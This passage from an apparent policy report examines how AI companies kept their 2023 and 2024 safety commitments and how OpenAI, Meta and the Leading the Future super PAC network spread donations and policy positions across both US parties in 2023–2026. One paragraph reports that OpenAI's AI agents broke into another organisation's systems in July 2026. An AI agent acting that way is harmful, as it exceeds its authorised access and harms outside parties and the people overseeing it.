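OpenAI kept publishing reports on malicious uses of its models after the change of president. It released them in October 2024, before the election, and then in February, June and October 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic continued to publish a detailed document with each new family of models, and by July 2026 it was also issuing risk reports every three to six months.

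The index credited Google DeepMind with strong watermarking. Anthropic, whose models had produced only text, said in August 2025 that it was exploring watermarking with industry and academia. By July 2026 it said it was "preparing for compliance with applicable laws by the relevant legal deadlines". Regulation was taking over from a voluntary promise, roughly as expected in the 2023 text.

The seventh commitment was the most politically exposed. Bias and discrimination had been central to Biden's approach, but Trump's order did not mention discrimination. People of Color in Tech reported that several technology companies had dropped language about diversity. Anthropic still listed research on discriminatory outputs in July 2026, though by then it had added research on political even-handedness, a subject closer to the new administration's concerns. That addition may have been a political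 adjustment, but a company whose chatbot serves voters of both parties also has commercial reasons to study even-handedness.

In the eighth commitment, companies promised Biden that they would support the training of students and workers. Anthropic continued this kind of work under Trump, and by August 2025 it was describing its investment in cybersecurity education for schools as part of the "Pledge to America's Youth", a Trump administration initiative.

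Weight security remains the hardest commitment to judge. The Future of Life Institute does not try to assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, it did so because it could not rule out that the model had reached a danger threshold in its own safety policy, so the White House commitment may have played no part.

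None of this evidence shows any of the four companies openly abandoning a 2023 commitment. But much of it consists of the companies' own descriptions, which the Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot independently verify, and the index leaves out the other twelve signatories, including Microsoft and Amazon. The practices known to have continued also benefit the companies: testing and bounties reveal faults that would embarrass them after release, and published reports reassure business customers. The companies would have reason to continue these practices without the promise, so the fact that they did is poor evidence that the promise was binding. Securing model weights would be a better test because it is expensive and almost invisible from outside, but that also means outsiders cannot tell whether the companies have done it.

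### The Seoul commitments as a second test

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made a set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, to the British and South Korean governments. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts sixteen companies that agreed at the summit and four that joined later (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*). Because the companies made their promises to more than one government, a new American president should have affected these promises less than the White House commitments.

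The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models, set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. If they could not keep the risk below the threshold, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to publish a safety framework, a policy setting out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. This promise is much easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments, because a company has either published such a document or not. The framework was due by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration.

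The Midas Project (2025) reported that month that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral, had not fulfilled every part of the promise. But companies kept publishing frameworks after Trump took office. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found in November that at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them during 2025.

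The latest full count, from December 2025, is 12 of 20. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories as follows.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published a related document only (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| Published nothing (6) | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

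The Future of Life Institute's evidence from June 2026 covers seven of these companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still had frameworks, while Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still did not.

The change of president does not appear to have been the main obstacle, since American companies did better than the rest. Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, compared with three of the nine based elsewhere, and none of the three Chinese companies did. The two American exceptions, IBM and Inflection, had also signed the 2023 commitments, on which both scored well below the leading companies.

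This comparison does not prove that the American companies published their frameworks because they had promised to in Seoul. Most of the largest AI developers are American, and the largest developers had the most staff to write such documents and the most critics demanding them. They also faced new legal duties under a European code of practice and SB 53. The code, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to give regulators a framework, and SB 53 requires large developers to publish one. Companies that published a framework or kept one online in 2026 may have done so more because of these rules than because of the Seoul promise. Mistral signed the code, so it may have given regulators a framework that the public has not seen.

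Many of the published frameworks promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all 12 against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 54%, so unrealistic standards do not fully explain the low scores. The paper also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Outsiders cannot easily tell when a company has broken a promise worded this way.

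The grades cover only what the companies wrote, not whether they acted on it. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had substantially implemented their frameworks. The institute recorded implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) described the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain, partly because there are no standardised outside audits.

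A company can also change the promises in its framework while keeping the framework online. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. All four still count among the 12 companies that published a framework.

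## OpenAI and Meta: donations and public positions from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and Meta, two of the companies that weakened their pledges to pause, moved closer to Donald Trump after he won the presidency in November 2024. Both were also preparing for a Democratic Congress before voters elected one in November 2026. The timing helps to distinguish hedging from attempts to gain access or avoid punishment.

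OpenAI's record consists of its executives' gifts and the company's statements, while Meta has spent tens of millions of dollars from its own treasury.

### Gifts to Trump's inauguration

In December 2024 Meta gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) credited the gift to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, but the *Wall Street Journal* story it linked to named the company as the donor. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money the same month. Altman said he was eager to support the effort to keep America ahead and that Trump would lead the country into the age of AI. Amazon, Google and Nvidia gave $1 million each.

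These gifts came after the election, too late to be hedges. Google and Amazon had also given smaller amounts to Joe Biden's inauguration in 2021, so part of their giving may be routine. Meta had given nothing to Biden's inauguration or to Trump's first one, but it had particular reasons to start in 2024. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison in a book published that September, and the Federal Trade Commission was about to take Meta to trial over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

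### OpenAI's record

| Date | Money | Public statements on regulation | Who held or was expected to hold power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Altman gives towards Biden's re-election | May: Altman asks the Senate for a licensing agency | Biden, a Republican House and a Democratic Senate |
| August 2024 | – | OpenAI opposes California's safety bill SB 1047 | Biden; presidential race undecided |
| December 2024 | Altman gives $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund | – | Trump and a Republican Congress about to take office |
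| May 2025 | – | Altman tells the Senate that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" | Trump and a Republican Congress |
| Later in 2025 | Brockman gives $25 million to MAGA Inc. | November: OpenAI urges AI developers to agree on safety principles | Trump and a Republican Congress |
| June 2026 | – | OpenAI proposes mandatory federal testing with no power to block releases | Republicans; midterms five months away |
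| September 2026 | – | OpenAI asks Congress for binding rules and backs four California bills | Republicans; industry preparing for Democratic gains |
| October 2026 | Press reports that Brockman cancelled a further $25 million gift | – | Republicans; Democratic gains projected |
| 1 November 2026 | – | OpenAI announces a campaign for "speed limits" | Two days before the midterms |
| 22–30 November 2026 | – | OpenAI's leaders call for limits on AI capabilities | Democrats had won both chambers of the next Congress |

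Before 2024, Altman donated mainly to Democrats and gave six-figure sums to support Biden. In a 2016 blog post he compared Trump's rise to Germany in the 1930s. On 21 January 2025 he joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a huge data centre project. The next day he posted that watching the president more carefully had changed his view of him. That July he wrote that the Democrats had moved away from his beliefs and that he felt politically homeless.

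Altman may have changed his mind sincerely. But he announced the change when Trump had just taken office and was promoting OpenAI's largest investment, so his new position also suited his commercial interest. His sincerity would be easier to believe if he had expressed this view before the election, when doing so could have harmed his interests.

Greg Brockman's $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. supported one party after it had won, so it was not a hedge in itself. At the end of 2025 he wrote on X that he and his wife had started giving to support policies that advance American innovation and dialogue between government and the technology industry. In early 2026 he told *Wired* that the donations served OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity. These reasons make it hard to separate personal from corporate giving, because Brockman was using his own money for what he regarded as the company's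 purpose. They are also consistent with an attempt to gain access to a president whose decisions affected OpenAI.

Anastasakos mentioned reports that Brockman had since cancelled a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

OpenAI also has links to Democrats. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, worked in Bill Clinton's White House. In September 2026, *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer's daughter amid regulatory talks* (Valora, 2026) reported that the company had hired Jessica Schumer, the daughter of the Democratic leader in the Senate, for its policy team. The hire looks more like corporate hedging than Brockman's donation does, because the company itself made it, two months before the midterms. But companies hire well-connected people whether or not an election is near, and one appointment is weak evidence of a plan.

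### From licensing to "disastrous"

On 16 May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that failed to meet safety standards. He also recommended independent audits. Six days later Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*, which suggested an international authority to inspect the most powerful systems. It also said developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grew each year. The three wanted these rules to apply only to the most powerful systems. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, they warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar".

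Altman took a different position on 8 May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a company could release a powerful model would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. He still supported some light federal rules, and he said that complying with fifty sets of state rules would be very difficult. A month earlier, OpenAI had added a line to its safety framework about what it might do if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

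Republicans had won the White House and the Senate between the two hearings, so Altman may have been telling each Senate what its majority wanted to hear. But OpenAI had also opposed binding rules while Democrats were in power. In 2023, *Time* reported that the company had lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose models out of the "high-risk" category of the EU's AI Act. In August 2024, when Democrats held the White House and controlled California's government, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made large developers follow safety plans, and argued that such rules belonged at the federal level.

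The critic jeanne-s concludes from OpenAI's lobbying that the company has consistently opposed binding regulation while claiming to support it. In this view, OpenAI's interests stayed the same and only Altman's public language changed. The European and Californian cases support this, though a company can sincerely favour a licensing law and still object to particular bills.

Competition is another possible reason. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's at a reported fraction of the cost, and senators spent much of the May 2025 hearing on how to stay ahead of China. If licensing delayed American models, it would now hurt OpenAI, and arguably the country, more than had seemed likely in 2023.

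### Support for binding rules returned before the election

OpenAI began moving back towards regulation while Republicans still held the White House and both chambers of Congress. In November 2025 it called for shared standards among leading developers and for public oversight in proportion to capabilities, according to Rediff (2025). In January 2026 the company addressed candidates of both parties. *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections* (Jones, 2026) describes its proposals, which included free access to basic AI tools and a national tracker of productivity gains.

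On 3 June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation. According to MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026), the plan would build on state safety laws, strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and prepare the country for wider risks from AI. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models, but its role would be to "recommend mitigations — not to approve or block deployments", according to passages quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The plan was therefore weaker than the licensing Altman had requested in 2023, which would have let an agency stop a company from operating a model.

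OpenAI was still asking for more than the Trump administration offered. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* reported in August 2026 that the administration's executive order relied on a classified, voluntary testing programme, and that CAISI's staff had reportedly spent weeks under a stop-work order. A wish to please the party in power therefore cannot explain OpenAI's position.

In July Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, gave the company's approach the name "reverse federalism": states would adopt similar safety laws, and Congress would later turn them into a national standard. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, went further on 9 September. He wrote that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. He also announced OpenAI's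 support for four California bills:

- SB 813, on independent organisations that assess AI risks
- AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors
- SB 1119, on protecting children who use companion chatbots
- AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic DNA

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and said it had reconsidered because of a "recent jump in capabilities". However, OpenAI risked little by endorsing them, because all four bills had already passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature. Its support could still influence the governor, but it came too late to win legislative votes.

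### The "speed limits" campaign

Two days before the midterms, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that OpenAI would begin a policy and publicity campaign immediately after the vote, "to try to get in sync with the new Washington". Lehane's team had been collecting proposals since August, some new and some repackaged. The main safety proposal was mandatory safeguards, which Lehane called "speed limits", on the most powerful systems. The company also planned to offer communities more influence over data centres, help workers through disruption, and press for international standards. It intended to call its data centres "AI compute campuses".

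Lehane told VandeHei and Allen that OpenAI's priorities were a response to "rapidly advancing capabilities". He was also thinking about the next presidential race, and called the midterms a "movie trailer" for it. A day later, *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a memo in which Lehane warned that supporting a moratorium on data centres could become the 2028 candidates' equivalent of having voted for the Iraq war in 2002. The campaign thus asked for safety rules while warning against a policy that would limit OpenAI's construction plans.

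On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the first major proposal after the vote. He called for common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time. But 凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026) noted that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should lie or when it should take effect, and that Trump opposed broad restrictions on AI development.

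On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grew. Anthropic's chief executive had called for a "speed limit" a few hours earlier.

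Lehane had promised a campaign for mandatory safeguards before the election, but the limits Pachocki proposed afterward would be promises among companies. Such an agreement could hold if each developer could check the others and had reason to fear that its own breach would end the arrangement. Nobody could yet tell whether a company had broken it, because the proposal lacked a numerical limit, a start date and a way to verify compliance.

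### Does politics explain OpenAI's changes?

Rising AI capabilities can explain much of what OpenAI did in 2026, and the company also took some actions that slowed its own work. After its AI agents broke into another organisation's systems in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, TechSpot reported. A company that wanted only to impress Democrats could have given speeches without delaying its work, although OpenAI also had lawsuits and angry customers to worry about after the break-in.

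Model capabilities cannot fully explain OpenAI's changes in position. Its models were far more capable in May 2025 than in May 2023, yet Altman had moved away from strict regulation. If capability alone determined the company's position, he should have wanted a licensing agency more in 2025. Some other factor, such as competition with China or the change of government, must have contributed to the shift.

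Hedging does not explain all of the evidence either. OpenAI published its plan for mandatory testing in June 2026 and asked for binding rules in September, months before anyone knew the election result. A company hedging its political bets would have acted then, but so would one alarmed by its own models, and many of the proposals were older than the campaign. In 2023, under a Democratic president, OpenAI had suggested limiting the growth of capabilities, and in 2025, under a Republican one, it had called for common standards. Politics better explains when OpenAI publicised these ideas and how it worded them than where they came from.

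Some of the campaign is clearly a response to public opinion. VandeHei and Allen described a bipartisan backlash against data centres, and OpenAI would have had reason to respond to it whichever party won. Its offer to the communities that host data centres and the plan to rename the buildings have little to do with frontier safety.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest in its safety proposals. Lehane wanted national requirements to apply only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems. Small developers would be exempt, so the proposal does not look like an attempt to crush new competitors. But it would bind OpenAI's closest rivals as well as OpenAI, and a developer that slows down alone loses customers to the others. OpenAI could therefore gain from common limits even if it sincerely considered them necessary. According to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), Altman offered to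 act first to some extent, saying in mid-September that OpenAI would slow AI development without waiting for Congress.

OpenAI wrote in its 2026 principles that it must be prepared to update its positions as it learns more, and it promised to explain when, how and why its operating principles change. Its behavior under the new Congress will be a better test of its motives. A company that fears its own models should keep asking for mandatory rules even if Trump threatens a veto and Democrats turn to other issues.

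### Meta's record

| Date | Money | Public statements and policy | Who held or was expected to hold power |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Zuckerberg says he will not repeat his 2020 election grants | He regrets yielding to pressure from the Biden administration over Covid posts | Biden; presidential race undecided |
| December 2024 | $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund | – | Trump and a Republican Congress about to take office |
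| January 2025 | $25 million to settle a lawsuit by Trump | Meta ends its US fact-checking programme and loosens its speech rules | Trump takes office on 20 January |
| July 2025 | – | Meta refuses to sign the EU's code of practice for AI | Trump and a Republican Congress |
| By February 2026 | $65 million for four super PACs | Meta supports state candidates friendly to AI | Republicans in Washington; control of states varies |
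| July–August 2026 | Super PACs return $25 million | – | Republicans; midterms approaching |
| October 2026 | Press reveals $5 million for Trump's White House ballroom | Meta announces its policy chief's departure and assembles a bipartisan team | Republicans; Democratic gains projected |

### The policy changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, thirteen days before Trump's inauguration, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop paying independent fact-checkers to review posts in the United States. Users would instead add notes to misleading posts. Meta also removed some restrictions on what people could say about subjects such as immigration and gender. Zuckerberg himself linked the change to politics, saying the recent elections felt like "a cultural tipping point" towards prioritising speech.

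Joel Kaplan, a Republican who had just become Meta's policy chief, defended the decision on *Fox & Friends*. He blamed government "pressure" for the company's removal of posts about vaccines and Covid-19 during the Biden years (Ecarma, 2026, *How Fox News learned to love Meta*).

There is some evidence that Zuckerberg believed in the new policy. He gave a long speech defending free expression in 2019, and *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief* (Allen, 2026) cites associates of Kaplan who said he had argued internally for consistency on those principles even when they were unpopular. In August 2024, Zuckerberg wrote to the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee that the Biden administration had been wrong to press Meta over Covid posts, that he regretted not objecting more openly, and that he would stay neutral in that year's election. The presidential race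 was still open, so the letter could have been a hedge as well as a statement of belief.

Zuckerberg's convictions explain the direction of Meta's January changes better than their timing. He could have ended fact-checking in any year since his 2019 speech, but he waited until a president who wanted the change was about to take office. Later in January, Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the 2021 suspension of his accounts, which suggests that it wanted better relations with him.

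These changes concerned social media, not the safety of AI models, but the fact-checking programme resembled a voluntary safety commitment because no American law required it. Facebook started the programme in December 2016, after critics blamed the site for spreading false stories during that year's election. It lasted eight years, through a change from a Republican to a Democratic president, and ended when keeping it became politically riskier. Meta kept its AI safety framework after Trump returned to office, as the Seoul record shows, perhaps because he and his supporters cared much less about it than about fact-checking.

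### Super PACs for both parties

Meta's ordinary corporate PAC gives to both parties almost equally. contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc.: PAC contributions to Congress* counts gifts to 83 Republicans and 63 Democrats among current members from 2021 to 2026, out of 148 recipients in all. On the hedging index described earlier, Meta would score

1 − |83 − 63| / (83 + 63) = 0.86,

compared with an average of 0.624 among donors in the study by Christensen and colleagues. The figure is approximate because it leaves out candidates who lost or have since left Congress. Meta lists "political balance" among its criteria for giving, and says that the personal political preferences of its executives play no part.

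But the PAC gave these members only $663,200 in total, about a hundredth of the $65 million that Meta committed to super PACs. The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* described four groups. Two were new: Forge the Future for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. Of the two older groups, the American Technology Excellence Project, the largest of the four, received $45 million and supports candidates of both parties, while the other, whose initials spell META, works in California. The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* noted that several of the groups became known only through federal disclosures.

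Accounts of the total differ. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* reports $65 million for the two new groups alone, on top of the $45 million. Anastasakos cites later *New York Times* figures of $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for the California group, so $65 million appears to be the total for all four groups.

Commercial interest explains Meta's super PACs, one for each party, at least as well as hedging does. Meta supported Republicans in Texas, where they dominate and where it is building three data centres. In California, where Democrats dominate, it spent about $1.2 million on Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor. Backing likely winners, as the business PACs in Snyder's study did, would produce the same split. Meta also concentrated its spending on states that were considering AI laws or moratoriums on data centres,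 which suggests a narrower purpose than hedging.

Meta's political spending is also relevant to its safety promises, because the company supported candidates who were less likely to pass state rules that could penalise a broken promise. The company had already declined to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025.

In July and August 2026, the American Technology Excellence Project returned $22 million to Meta, nearly half of what it had received, and the California group returned $3 million. A Meta spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and declined to explain them. Meta may have decided that money from an AI developer would hurt candidates as voters became more hostile to the industry, or it may have had fewer primaries left that it cared about. A company hedging between the parties would have no obvious reason to withdraw money from both shortly before an uncertain election.

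### Meta's preparations for a Democratic Congress

*Meta und Co. kommen bei den Demokraten angekrochen* (Knuchel, 2026) reports that by early September 2026 technology companies were courting Democrats again and hiring advisers to prepare for possible investigations. They also stayed on good terms with the president. Zuckerberg attended a White House lunch on 29 September and joined other executives in signing Trump's accord on superintelligence. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) describes industry leaders preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House.

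On 20 October Allen reported that Kaplan would leave Meta in 2027, after a transition led by executives from both parties. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections*, connected the announcement with a projected Democratic victory. Axios reported on 31 October that Meta had built a bipartisan team to win influence with both sides. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta hires bipartisan political team*, listed seven people whom the company had hired or promoted:

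| Worked for Democrats | Worked for Republicans |
|---|---|
| Michael Hacker, aide to Representative Jim Clyburn | Josh Raffel, official in the Trump administration |
| Nick Schmit, aide to Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo | Pat Trueman, official on Trump's 2024 campaign |
| Brian Rice, aide to John Kerry as secretary of state | C.J. Mahoney, official in the Trump administration |
| | Tucker Bounds, spokesman for John McCain's 2008 campaign |

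The list contains more Republicans than Democrats, and it leaves out the most senior person involved, Meta's president Dina Powell McCormick, who is taking over external affairs. Rudl (2026), in *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta*, emphasised her excellent contacts with Republicans and the new leadership's closeness to the Trump administration. Meta was adding Democrats without giving up its connections to Trump, whose term ends in January 2029.

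This reorganisation fits the definition of hedging better than anything else in Meta's record. Meta made the appointments itself, prepared for either result, and did most of the work before the vote. Neither personal conviction nor new evidence about AI risk explains why a company would recruit former aides to both Trump and Kerry. Ordinary business needs may explain part of it. Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and a company with that much business in Washington needs people who know both parties, whichever party is expected to win. Some of the seven had also been in their posts for months, including Mahoney, who became chief legal officer in January 2026.

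Meta had tried to adapt to a Democratic government before, with little success. After the 2020 presidential election, it spent almost a year looking for a prominent Democrat to run its lobbying team, but many of those it approached turned it down. Varnham O'Regan reported in *Meta Brings Back Republican to Top Lobbying Job* that the company gave the job back to a Republican, Kevin Martin. In 2026 Meta found Democrats willing to join, but its closeness to Trump may still count against it. VandeHei and Allen expected Democrats to make technology executives with close ties to the president top targets for scrutiny. Democrats could ask about the $5 million that Meta gave towards Trump's ballroom, which the *Washington Post* revealed less than three weeks before the election.

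## Leading the Future: one funding network with an arm for each party

Meta paid for separate Republican and Democratic super PACs from its own treasury. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs in the 2026 midterms, also had an arm for each party, but four people supplied 99% of the money its super PACs reported raising from donors. The network wanted politicians of both parties to support one national framework for AI in place of differing state laws.

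### A model from the crypto industry

Technology executives and investors launched Leading the Future in August 2025 and said it would have $100 million. Its leaders came from opposite parties, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million...*. Josh Vlasto had worked for Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt had been digital director of Republican Mitt Romney's campaign. Vlasto was also a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC network, whose success Leading the Future hoped to repeat.

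*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who want stricter rules, and giving money to allies in both parties. In 2024 Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and helped unseat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of crypto. Other politicians could see the risk of opposing the industry. Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) attributes the law to the spending, though the order of events does not prove it.

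Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's tracker of technology money, lists four super PACs and one nonprofit in the AI network.

| Group | Role | Independent expenditures, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Raises money and passes it to the other committees | None |
| Think Big | Works in Democratic races | $18.8 million |
| American Mission | Works in Republican races | $16.3 million |
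| Building the Future | Supports candidates who favour data centres; began advertising in October 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) that campaigns on issues and need not name its donors | Not public |

Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog that filed a complaint about the network, observed that the two party arms had virtually identical mission statements. Both arms promised to back candidates "who champion a pro-innovation, pro-AI vision", and only the name of the party differed.

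Their advertising was less alike, with the same donors paying to elect both Trump's allies and his opponents. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an American Mission advertisement that praised Chris Gober, a Republican candidate, as a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto super PACs in Illinois Democratic primaries focused on promises to fight Trump's administration.

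The Campaign Legal Center cites an October 2025 NBC News report that the new super PAC had irked the White House. If the network's plan to help Democrats was the reason, hedging had weakened its position with the party in power.

### The announced total and the filings

In April 2026 Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The super PACs' federal filings account for a little over half of that.

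| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| Anna Brockman, his wife | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| Ron Conway, investor | Think Big | $500,000 |
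| Lonsdale Enterprises, linked to Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of Palantir | American Mission | $250,000 |
| Perplexity, AI company | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| **Total** | | **$75.85 million** |

Some published totals are higher because they count money twice. The Citation Needed tracker's total of $80.8 million includes all $5.5 million that Think Big received in 2025, but Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that $5 million of Think Big's money came from Leading the Future itself. The Campaign Legal Center reached "over $125 million" by adding $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz to the $50 million from the firm's two founders. It probably counted the same money twice, because neither tracker lists a separate gift from the firm and Citation Needed credits the founders' $50 million to the firm.

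That leaves about $64 million of the announced total outside the super PACs' filings. Some of it may have gone to Build American AI, whose donors are secret. The network may also have counted pledges as money raised. Its announced total was $125 million at the end of 2025 and grew by roughly $15 million in the next few months, while the filings show $25 million in new gifts from Andreessen and Horowitz. The earlier total therefore probably included some of those gifts as pledges. Pledges can also fall through, as Greg Brockman's second $25 million reportedly did.

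### Payments through Delaware companies

Voters can look up the super PACs' funders but cannot easily find out whom they paid. In its May 2026 complaint to the FEC, the Campaign Legal Center alleged that Think Big had sent 96.8% of its spending to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission about 94% to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were formed in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website or any apparent client outside the network.

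Think Big's February *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) lists $124,722 for digital advertising against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York, with Lantern as the recipient. The report does not show who made or placed the advertisements.

The legal question is whether Lantern and Summit Ridge are real contractors. Under a 1983 FEC opinion, a committee need not list the firms its contractor hires if the contractor is separate from the committee, negotiates at arm's length and expects to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argued that the two companies met none of these conditions. The super PACs denied wrongdoing. The complaint could fail even if its facts are right, because three commissioners read the rule more narrowly in 2022 when they voted to dismiss a similar case against a pro-Trump committee.

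The payments continued, and by late October the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarised. This arrangement hides whether the Republican and Democratic arms used the same consultants, though it does not hide the main donors. It also makes it harder to check whether a super PAC shared a contractor with a candidate's campaign, which is one way illegal coordination can happen.

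### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future made Bores its first target. Bores, a state assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. He was not close to being the front-runner, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*.

CNBC reported that Bores had pushed for a stricter version of the law that New York finally adopted. Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the bill's reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future supported the weaker act but still spent about $8 million against Bores.

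Public First, a rival network that favours stronger safeguards and that Anthropic helped to fund, defended Bores. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on this one candidate, out of $50.7 million in all their primaries. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million of that, which leaves about $13 million from Public First. Fortune (2026) put the support for Bores at $19 million, but included other super PACs that favour AI safety.

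Bores, Leading the Future's target, lost his race for Congress in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres. After his victory, he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). But Public First and its allies spent more to promote Bores than Leading the Future spent to attack him, so his rise may owe as much to their advertising as to the backlash. Vlasto said the network would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

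It is unclear whether the result will deter other legislators from sponsoring strict AI bills. Sponsors may now expect an expensive attack, which is the deterrent Fairshake's method relies on. But they may also expect even more spending in their defence, which crypto's critics rarely had. Before the votes came in, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the crypto playbook does not work for AI.

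### The balance between the parties

The lead super PAC gave its two arms, Think Big and American Mission, $5 million each on 15 December 2025 and again on 24 February 2026. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported $10 million more for each arm in the second quarter. The identical sums strongly suggest that the super PAC deliberately balanced its funding between the parties.

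The candidates did not receive equal shares. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) lists 16 Democrats whom the committee supported, plus Bores, whom it opposed. Citation Needed counts 50 candidates for the whole network, so the other 33 must be Republicans. The hedging index described earlier runs from 0 for a donor that supports one party to 1 for an even split. By candidates supported, it is

H = 1 − |33 − 16| / (33 + 16) = 0.65.

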